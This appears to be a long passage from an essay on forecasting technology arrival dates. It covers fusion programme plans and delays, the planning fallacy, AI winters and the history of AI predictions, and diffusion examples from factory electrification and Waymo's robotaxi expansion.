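Between the late 1960s and 1996, the best triple product in a tokamak rose more than ten thousandfold, doubling about every two years. Japan's JT-60 then reached roughly half the level needed for ignition. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) puts the best Q achieved with deuterium and tritium at about 0.6.

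A forecaster who applied the arrival-time formula in 1996 would have expected the last doubling of the triple product by about 1998, but no tokamak achieved it in the next quarter century. The triple product had grown because governments kept building larger machines, and after the 1980s they stopped. Progress along an experience curve stalls in a similar way when orders stop.

### The five budgets of the 1976 plan

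A conditional forecast says what will happen if something else happens first. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), is an unusually explicit example. It set out five levels of funding, called Logics, and gave each a separate date for a demonstration reactor, a power station that companies could copy. The costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until that reactor starts.

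| Plan | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level | perhaps never | not given | not given |
| Logic II: moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| Logic IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

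From Logic II to Logic IV, the faster plans cost less in total because most of the money would go on running laboratories, and finishing 12 years sooner would save 12 years of salaries. Logic V is the exception because it includes many more large machines, which would nearly double the cost of construction.

Congress provided about $4.5 billion for fusion from 1978 to 1998, based on Rowberg's figures converted to 1978 dollars with Rowberg's inflation adjustment. That was 29% of what Logic III required over the same years. In the first three years, spending slightly exceeded Logic II, at $944 million against $923 million. Logic II then called for steady increases, but the actual budget stayed level until 1984 and fell after that. By 1998 it was $99 million, compared with $683 million in Logic II.

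Politicians had meanwhile adopted the date without providing the budget for it. In 1976 officials expecting smaller budgets told Congress not to expect a demonstration reactor before 2005 to 2010. The responsible committee called the delay unacceptable and told them to aim for the late 1990s. In 1980 Congress passed an Act that set 2000 as the target for what Dean describes as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but it never appropriated the money. Someone who read the Act as a forecast would have been badly misled, even though nobody had made a mistake about physics.

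### Whether money would have met the date

The plan's defenders can say that its forecast has never failed. The plan forecast a reactor in 1998 if the government spent $15.5 billion, but the government spent less than a third of that, and no reactor appeared. The plan had also warned that at the lowest level of funding a practical reactor might never come. The United States built none of the large machines that were supposed to follow the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), so engineers couldn't learn from them. Dean, who chaired the planning group and so has a reputation at stake, thinks magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if the government had built one cancelled machine, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, in the early 1990s.

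The plan's dates also depended on progress in physics and engineering. Under the Logic III budget, ERDA expected the reactor in 1995 if the physics results were good and in 2005 if they were poor. It also listed 21 areas in which researchers had to succeed, including materials, tritium processing and maintenance, so the slowest area would set the date. In 1979 GAO, the congressional audit office, warned that fusion was still in basic research and that it was premature to assume anyone had identified all the problems.

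The funded parts of the programme are a better test. Congress paid for TFTR, which under the 1976 plan was to start in mid-1981 and be the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium. It first ran in December 1982, about a year and a half late. It did not use tritium until December 1993, and it never reached breakeven. Falling budgets explain some of the delay in using tritium, but not the late start.

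Official estimates also lengthened before the budget fell. In 1980 the target for a demonstration reactor was 20 years away. By 1984 the Department of Energy was telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, though the programme's funding was about the same as in 1980. The comparison is imperfect, since practical power comes later than a demonstration and officials may have expected the cuts.

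The clearest evidence comes from a different kind of fusion, pursued at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California. NIF fires lasers at a pellet of fuel and crushes it so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart. The facility belongs to the nuclear weapons programme, which Dean notes had fared considerably better than magnetic fusion. In 2004 Dean wrote that NIF aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. It succeeded on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The government had paid for the machine and kept it running, but ignition still came about 12 years after the target date, which had been only six years away when Dean wrote.

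So the defence is partly right. More money would almost certainly have brought a reactor closer, and the low budget alone is enough to explain why there was none in 1998. But a full budget might still not have produced one by then. TFTR took about 1.3 times as long as planned to start, and NIF took three times as long as planned to reach ignition. If Logic III had been fully funded and slipped by the same factors, its 22-year schedule would have ended somewhere between 2005 and 2042. Two cases are too few to give a reliable range, but both imply a date after 1998.

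### What remains after a scientific result

NIF's 2022 result gave almost no information about when a fusion power station would open, although it led to much talk of clean power. The gain of 1.5 compares the fusion energy only with the energy of the laser light that reached the target. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to make that light, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. NIF also fired roughly once a day, whereas a power station of this kind would have to ignite several pellets a second.

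Tokamaks have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose one heats its plasma with 50 megawatts and has a Q of 10, ten times breakeven, so it produces 500 megawatts of fusion power. All 550 megawatts end up as heat, and a turbine turns 40% of that into 220 megawatts of electricity. If the heating equipment is 40% efficient, it needs 125 megawatts of electricity to deliver 50 megawatts to the plasma. Magnets, pumps and refrigeration take another 75. That leaves the station 20 megawatts to sell, about as much as a few large wind turbines produce. At a Q of 25, with the same heating power, it would have 320.

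A fusion station must also make its own tritium fuel, and no machine has yet run on tritium that it made itself. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running. The world's civilian supply is around half of that, most of it a by-product of one type of nuclear reactor, and half of any stock decays every 12 years. To make tritium, a station would surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Since some neutrons miss the lithium, designers have to add a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra ones.

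The neutrons also damage the reactor. They carry about 80% of the energy, pass through the magnetic field and knock atoms out of place in the surrounding metal, which becomes brittle and radioactive. To learn how long a wall would last, engineers need to expose samples to a similar bombardment for years. The 1976 plan set aside $500 million for a test reactor to do this, far more than for any other supporting facility, but the United States never built it.

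The station has to shut down while robots replace its worn-out walls, which limits how much of the year it can run. Nearly all the cost of fusion power would be in construction, so a station that runs 40% of the time must charge about twice as much for its electricity as one that runs 80% of the time. At that price, it could find no buyers even if it worked exactly as designed. Rowberg judged that solving the engineering problems would probably be as hard as proving the science. Wurzel and Hsu caution that the triple product is only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercial.

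### ITER, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Helion in late 2026

ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, is the machine that should take magnetic fusion past breakeven. Its partners are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The design work began after a US–Soviet summit in 1985, and the partners signed the agreement to build it in 2006. Its aim is a Q of 10, but it will have no turbine. Its official starting date has moved three times:

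| Schedule set in | Start of operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

Over 18 years of work, the starting date slipped by 18 years. Part of the latest delay comes from a change in what counts as the start. The earlier dates were for a first plasma, a brief test in an incomplete machine, while the 2034 date is for the start of research in a much more complete one. The date for burning deuterium and tritium slipped by only four years, from 2035 to 2039.

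The latest delay came from the pandemic, which held up factories, and from faulty parts, rather than from a lack of money. Engineers discovered that sections of the vacuum vessel did not fit together accurately enough to weld and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked, and they had to remove a module they had already installed. Such faults are hard to allow for in a schedule because nobody knows about them when writing it.

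The work has gone well since then. In July 2026 World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that the sixth of the tokamak's nine modules was in place almost six months early. On 25 and 26 November a crew lowered the seventh, which weighs 1,400 tonnes, between two others with 5 centimetres to spare on each side. According to 凤凰网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), ITER says assembly is six months ahead of the 2024 schedule and expects to install the last two modules in the second quarter of 2027. Welders then have to join the nine sections into a closed ring.

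Private companies give much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses stronger magnets to build a smaller tokamak. In 2018 it planned to run its test machine, SPARC, in 2025 and to have a power station working within 15 years. At the start of 2026 it was installing SPARC's magnets and expected to switch the machine on in 2027, but it still promised the power station for the early 2030s. SPARC has slipped by two years while the power station's date has hardly moved, so the company now has less time to learn from SPARC before it must build the station.

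Helion, in Washington State, has kept its dates by changing what they refer to. It said in 2021 that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity, producing more than it uses, as soon as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the goal is now only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which Polaris could do while using far more than it makes. Helion explained that "net electricity" was not well defined, although the term is in common use. Helion also used to say that its first power station, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" in 2028, which it does not define on its website, and an executive has said that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

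Helion's design may be unable to work as forecast, however long the company takes. Neuhauser describes two physics papers from 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. The design also requires the fuel to stay much hotter than the electrons around it, and Karl Lackner found that it probably wouldn't. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than they assume, and before the fuel cools. If the physicists are right, the forecast for this design would be wrong even with a later date, and even if another company opens a fusion station in the 2030s.

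### The planning fallacy and reference classes

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects took longer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses, and the average prediction was 34 days. The average rose to 49 days when the students were asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

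So even the students' worst-case forecasts were too optimistic, probably because people plan by imagining the steps of the work and rarely imagine the ones that go wrong. Fusion companies may be optimistic for a different reason. The students gained nothing from predicting an early date, whereas Neuhauser writes that Helion's bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion.

Reference-class forecasting counters both honest and self-interested optimism because it ignores the steps of the plan. The forecaster measures how far similar finished projects overran and uses the distribution of those overruns to adjust the new plan. In 2004 the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg prepared such adjustments for Britain's Department for Transport. Railway planners had to add 40% to their cost estimate if they would accept an even chance of overspending, and 57% if they would accept only a one-in-five chance.

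Other large fusion machines are the obvious comparison for ITER. The Joint European Torus, in England, started on time in 1983. TFTR took about 1.3 times as long as planned. NIF and Wendelstein 7-X, a German machine with twisted magnets, each took roughly twice as long as planned. Applying these ratios to the ten years planned in ITER's 2024 schedule gives starting dates from 2034 to 2044, with a median of about 2040. ITER's own record is worse. Even if it starts in 2034, the time from its 2006 schedule to startup will be 2.8 times what was planned, and the time from its 2016 schedule will be twice what was planned.

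Four machines are a very small sample, and it includes only machines that were finished. The Compact Ignition Tokamak and its successor, the Tokamak Physics Experiment, would also belong in it, but the US government cancelled both. Leaving out cancelled projects makes fusion projects look more punctual than they were.

A start date before 2040 is also plausible. The ratios measure whole projects from the beginning, but by 2024 ITER had already built most of its components and found some of its worst faults. A fairer comparison would be with machines that were already half built when their managers set a new schedule, such as NIF. In 2000, after large overruns, NIF's managers rescheduled its completion for 2008, and they finished it in 2009. A similar delay would put ITER's start at about 2035, although NIF needed 13 more years after completion to ignite a pellet.

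## AI winters: promises, disappointment and lost funding

Fusion researchers can argue that governments never funded the programme that their predicted dates assumed. AI researchers did get money, partly because they had promised quick results, and they lost much of it when the results didn't come. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after expectations go unmet. Historians usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. It is less clear whether losing the money delayed AI or AI would have been late anyway.

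### What the founders predicted

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, published several predictions for the next ten years. Two of them were that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post, preserves the wording.

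Simon went further in 1960, predicting that in "much less than 25 years" machines would have the technical capability to replace people in every function of an organisation. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes the passage in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. In Life magazine, Darrach (1970) reported Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

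| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | 1997 | +29 years |
| A computer proves an important new theorem | 1958 | 1968 | depends on what counts as "important" | not scored |
| Machines can fill every function in an organisation | 1960 | before 1985 | not yet | more than +41 |
| A machine has an average person's general intelligence | 1970 | 1973–78 | not yet | at least +48 |

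The chess date is when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous website that collects failed AI forecasts. The 30 per cent rule would have allowed an error of three years. The theorem forecast can't be scored in the same way, because Simon and Newell didn't define "important".

Minsky's forecast is weaker evidence than Simon's because it depends on a journalist's account of a conversation. Minsky's 1967 book, as AGIRecord quotes it, made a vaguer forecast that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Anyone scoring this forecast would have to decide what "substantially" and "generation" meant.

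People remember these forecasts because they were so extreme, but most researchers seem to have been more cautious. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, surveyed 63 researchers. Their median answer for human-level AI was 50 years, according to *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. The questionnaire apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50, so some of them may have meant 30 or 40. Taken literally, the median answer points to the early 2020s, and under the 30 per cent rule it could still succeed until the late 2030s.

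### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

Machine translation lost its funding first. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating a few carefully chosen sentences. Over the next decade the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for systems meant to translate real Russian documents. In 1964 the three agencies commissioned a committee of experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess whether the money was well spent.

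In November 1966 the ALPAC committee reported "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" (Hutchins, 1996, *ALPAC*). The committee found that the US Air Force's translation service took 109 days to deliver a document with its machine system, because people had to correct and prepare the output, while outside translators took 65 days or more. Readers needed about twice as long for uncorrected machine output as for a good human translation. There was also no shortage of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month.

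The committee also noticed that the sentences from 1954 read better than the output of ten years later. Hutchins fairly calls this comparison flawed, because the 1954 system was built to handle only those sentences, while the later ones had to handle whatever text they were given. But anyone who forecast a date from the 1954 demonstration had made the same mistake, by treating results on those sentences as a guide to how soon a system could handle any text.

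The ALPAC report put government spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins went through the accounts and found that American research on machine translation had probably received $12–13 million. After the report, substantial American funding stopped for about 20 years.

ALPAC didn't cause all of the decline in machine translation research. Georgetown's project, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no funding since 1963, and three other university projects had ended by 1964. The University of Texas kept going until 1975. ALPAC's members also wanted research on language to continue. In a letter printed with ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, about twice Hutchins's estimate of previous annual funding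 for translation research. But the public and other scientists heard only that machine translation was hopeless.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his unfavourable assessment and several replies. Lighthill had spent two months reading and writing to researchers. In 1972, some of them told him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000.

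Lighthill compared these hopes with the results of 25 years of work. Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, and computers could not read handwriting. Meanwhile, engineers using conventional methods had built a system that landed aircraft more reliably than pilots. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but saw little reason to fund the general-purpose robots that were meant to connect the two. An introduction to the online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade.

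The missed promises may have served more to justify the council's funding cuts than to motivate them. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered the supposedly independent report beforehand. Haigh writes that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, the most important in the country.

Haigh also doubts that the 1970s were a winter at all. American AI laboratories did face tighter rules, but largely because Congress was worried during the Vietnam War about military influence on universities. In 1973 it barred the defence research agency ARPA (which then became DARPA) from funding work without a direct military use. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, which were supposedly the worst years. Membership figures don't measure funding,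 and a few famous laboratories may have suffered while the field grew. Still, interest in AI did not fall, so the period meets only half of the definition of a winter.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The second collapse, which nobody disputes, followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. The favourite example was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to work out the parts needed for each customer's order. XCON started with 480 rules. DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

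*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, reports that investors then backed so many new companies that one founder remembered a new one about every week. Two companies from MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, which was to include computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless Washington paid for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle.

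In response, Britain, which had lost confidence in AI ten years earlier, started the Alvey programme, Europe started ESPRIT, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised Congress military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. In its plan, it assumed that the existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

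In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to an AI conference. Within five years, DARPA's vehicles would have failed, the Fifth Generation would have gone nowhere, the start-ups would have collapsed, and researchers would be renaming their projects to hide the connection with AI. McDermott called this unlikely, but it proved a better forecast than any in the table above. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing effort to supercomputers for numerical work. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace specialists found they had to hire other specialists to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining rules, which few companies could afford. Lisp workstations lost their market as ordinary ones became fast enough, and Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without having built the conversational computers.

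Missed dates weren't the only cause. Haigh also mentions the Reagan administration's budget cuts, and compares expert systems with relational databases, which went from university prototypes to start-ups in the same years. Database start-ups, including Oracle, thrived because many companies could use a database without employing a team like DEC's 59 people. In South Korea, where public promises during the boom had been smaller, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

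### Whether the cuts postponed AI

A common explanation of the winters is a feedback loop in which a bold forecast attracts money, the missed date drives funders away, and the loss of money delays the technology further. This extra delay could be long. Suppose a machine needs $200 million of research. A cautious team forecasts 40 years, receives $5 million a year and finishes on time. A bold team promises the machine in ten years and receives $10 million a year. After ten years it has done half the work, and the angry funder cuts its budget to $2 million a year. The other half then takes 50 years, so the machine arrives after 60 years instead of the promised ten. Had the budget stayed at $10 million a year, the machine would have been only ten years late.

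However, if the funder had instead cut the budget to $5 million, the bold team would have finished after 30 years, ten years ahead of the cautious one. An exaggerated promise delays the machine only if the later budget falls below about $3.3 million. This may be one reason researchers who have been through an AI winter still promise early dates.

The calculation assumes that progress is proportional to funding. Critics of AI's early methods would deny that, and most of the evidence supports them.

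Chess is the clearest case, because Deep Blue won in 1997, well into the second winter. Simon and Newell's date was wrong mainly because of what Lighthill called the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the possibilities a program has to consider. If a player has 30 possible moves each turn, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much computing. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only about two moves further, and doubling a laboratory's computing budget adds only a fifth of a move. Lighthill, writing about theorem proving, thought this growth quickly cancelled the benefit of faster computers. That was too pessimistic for chess, because computer speed kept growing exponentially, which produced a slow but steady gain in how far programs could look ahead, and this was eventually enough. The computer industry paid for most of the improvement in speed, and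 the improvement continued when AI budgets fell.

In other areas, researchers were using methods that probably could not have worked with any amount of funding. *Machine Translation*, by Hutchins, describes how machine translation revived in the 1980s with new approaches. The systems people use now learn from more text than any computer could have stored in 1966. The deep learning behind today's AI grew out of neural networks, which the AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s dismissed or left out. Researchers who worked on neural networks during the AI winters called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, so extra funding for "AI" in 1975 or 1985 would mostly have paid for more hand-written rules.

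Cyc shows what happened when a project based on hand-written rules kept its funding. In 1983 Doug Lenat set out to give a computer an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, which he expected to take about 2,000 person-years. The system was then supposed to learn the rest by reading. An industrial consortium paid for the work until 1994, and a private company has continued it since. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat's vision has not come true.

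The funding cuts must have done some harm. DARPA's money for self-driving vehicles had supported work at Carnegie Mellon that later developers built on, and more of it might have brought their results sooner. Funding neural networks earlier might also have helped, but forecasts of quick success make that less likely, because funders who expect a working system in five years will pay for the approach that already has the best demonstration. The winters probably delayed particular projects by a few years, but slow computers and the wrong methods better explain the delays that lasted decades.

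### Who gains from an early or a late date

The planning fallacy explains some over-optimism, but forecasters also had reasons to prefer certain dates. Feigenbaum, who warned that America had to invest in expert systems immediately, co-founded three companies in the field. Founders need a date soon enough that investors will wait for it, while applicants for research grants do better with one that is close enough to justify the grant but too distant for anyone to check during the forecaster's career.

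Sceptics benefit from predicting late dates. A funding council that wants to close a laboratory can cite an expert who says the laboratory's goals are out of reach. A critic who says "not this century" also runs no more risk of embarrassment than an enthusiast who says "in 25 years".

To estimate the size of such biases, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares people who volunteered a public forecast of human-level AI with similar people who answered a survey. In about half of the surveys, the median date was 7 to 23 years later than in the public statements, and in the rest it was about the same. AI Impacts (2015) estimates the overall bias at less than a decade, which is small compared with the errors in the founders' forecasts.

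Among public forecasts made since 2000, researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, gave a median date of 2033 for its arrival. Other AI researchers gave 2051. The AGI researchers had more to gain from an early date, but people who already believe AGI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it, so the 18-year gap doesn't measure self-interest.

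### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The best-known study of AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Many of the forecasts pointed to a date 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made them. This was true of 21 of the 62 that the study attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones. (They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 named a date within five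 years of their own life expectancy.)

The study's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. The column the study used showed whether a forecast rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

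Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly:

| Group | Forecast AI in 10–25 years | Forecast AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

AI Impacts points out a different fault in the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that in 1990 ten people forecast AI in ten years and ten others forecast it in 30. By 2012 only the first ten have failed. Failed forecasts are always disproportionately short ones, however they were made, so their resemblance to the whole collection is weak evidence about recent forecasts. AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the collection, which left 65 forecasts. The six made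 before 1980 all predicted AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been below 2%.

Even if forecasts really did cluster around 20 years, the forecasters may not have been careless. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year should give it even odds of arriving within about 20 years. If ten years pass without AI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the right estimate is still 20 years away. But a constant estimate does show that forecasters had no measure of progress showing that AI was getting closer. Armstrong and Sotala thought this might be unavoidable if AI needed new insights as well as steady work, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved.

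### Forecasts of a third winter

Two winters led many people to expect another. Muehlhauser (2016) had already encountered the argument that past hype about AI was a reason to discount current forecasts, and in the following years commentators regularly warned that a third winter was near. It had not come by December 2026, when spending on AI was still rising. People who expected it in the first half of the 2020s were wrong about the date, but those who gave no date can still say it is yet to come, as believers in the videophone once did.

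Past winters are also a poor guide to the timing of another one because AI now earns money. Haigh argues that early AI depended heavily on a few government agencies because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed large and expensive computers, and had almost nothing to sell. Leading AI companies are still few and need expensive computers, but they have paying customers, so a missed date for human-level AI would not by itself end their income. A fall in funding would more likely begin with customers deciding that the products were not worth the price, as it did with expert systems.

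## From a working product to wide use

DEC's expert system worked, but few other companies could afford the staff to maintain one, so expert systems never spread far. Even successful technologies can spread slowly. In the hypothetical orchard example, 17 years passed between the first paid service and use in half of all orchards, so a forecaster who knew the first date exactly could still have badly misjudged the second.

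### What slows diffusion, and the logistic curve

New technology spreads slowly partly because people already own something that does the job. Suppose pruning equipment lasts 20 years and orchard owners replace it only when it wears out. Even if every owner who needed new equipment bought a pruning robot from the day it went on sale, only half of orchards would have one after ten years.

Most owners would wait longer than that. The robot may reach only trees that grow flat along wires, in which case the owner has to replant, and young trees take years to bear fruit. Economists call such spending complementary investment, and here it could cost more than the robot. Somebody also has to learn to run and repair the machine, and the owner has to reorganise the year's work, because a robot that prunes all winter replaces a crew that came for six weeks. Finally, the robot's unit cost, the cost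 of pruning each tree, has to be lower than the crew's. A robot that costs $50,000 a year adds $5 per tree in an orchard of 10,000 trees but only 50 cents in an orchard of 100,000, so large orchards buy first.

Each purchase makes the next one easier, since neighbours see the robot at work and local mechanics learn to fix it. Growth slows again when the only orchards left are the ones it suits least. Forecasters often describe this pattern with a logistic curve, which gives the share of orchards using the robot in year t as

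share = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₅₀)))

Here t₅₀ is the year in which the share reaches 50%, and r is the growth rate. On this curve the ratio of users to non-users grows exponentially at the rate r, so the arrival-time formula applies to that ratio. When 1% of owners have the robot, there is one user for every 99 non-users, and the number of years until half of owners have it is

ln(99) / r = 4.6 / r

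| Growth rate r | Share 3 years after reaching 1% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.2% | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| 0.30 | 2.4% | 15.3 | 22.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| 0.20 | 1.8% | 23.0 | 34.0 |

If r falls from 0.30 to 0.25, adoption reaches 50% three years later, but early data would hardly show the difference. Three years after adoption reached 1%, a survey of 1,000 owners would find about 24 users at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one, a gap that chance could easily produce.

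This version of the curve also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. If the robot suits only 60% of orchards, it takes 19 years instead of 15 to reach half of all orchards at a rate of 0.30. If it suits only 45%, it never reaches half, although the first few years of sales would look much the same.

### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

The economist Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. Yet at the turn of the century, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*, an article about David's work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the marked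 acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, nearly four decades after the first power stations.

Factory owners had reasons to delay electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The cheapest way to electrify was to replace the steam engine with one large electric motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that this gained almost nothing, because the shafts and the layout stayed the same. The gain came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own small motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them.

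To get the full benefit, an owner had to build a new factory, often while the old one still worked. David and Wright attribute the productivity gains to this new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker.

Anyone who predicted in 1882 that electricity would soon transform manufacturing was right about the direction but decades too early. The 40-year delay is a poor estimate for other technologies because it comes from a single case, which David chose because it resembled the slow payoff from computers. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David also calls such transitions path-dependent, meaning that their course depends on earlier events. For example, the delay might have been shorter if more steam-powered factories had already been due for replacement.

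### Waymo's cities, cars and rides

Waymo's passengers don't have to replace anything or learn much. The company itself makes the complementary investments in cars, depots and remote assistance, and it has to repeat many of them in each new city.

At the end of 2025 Waymo operated in five American cities. In September 2026 it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The size of its fleet and the number of rides grew more slowly. The fleet figures below come from estimates that Brooks quotes for August 2025 and from Bloomberg's breakdown by city, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

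| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cities | 5 (end of 2025) | 14 (September 2026) | 2.8 times in 8 months |
| Cars | about 1,800 (August 2025) | at least 3,800 (September 2026) | 2.1 times in about a year |
| Driverless rides in California | about 1.02 million (September 2025) | 1.53 million (September 2026) | 1.5 times in a year |

The number of cities grew fastest because a city counts as soon as the service opens, however small it is. Waymo had only dozens of cars in each of Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, compared with more than 1,200 in San Francisco. It also let people in gradually. It didn't open San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app until 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Herger counts 15 cities instead of 14 by treating San José as separate from San Francisco.

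Rides are a better measure of use, and California's regulator publishes ride counts. September's 1,528,823 rides were a record, but Hubbard points out that the third quarter had 3% fewer rides than the second. Over the same period, the miles driven by Waymo's cars rose 18%, and the share driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than demand grew, sent cars to prepare new areas, or spread them inefficiently while freeway access was only partly restored.

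If a mile costs Waymo the same with or without a rider, the larger share of empty miles raised the cost of each passenger mile by about 13% in one quarter. That increase should be temporary if Waymo was preparing new areas. If it has more cars than passengers need, it has less reason to keep expanding at this pace.

Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. In January 2026, when Waymo had promised to reach ten cities by the end of the year, he thought it unlikely that the number would then grow fivefold in 2027. He also noted that Waymo had made no promises about cities with regular heavy snow. Waymo has since passed ten cities, months ahead of its deadline, and opened in Denver.

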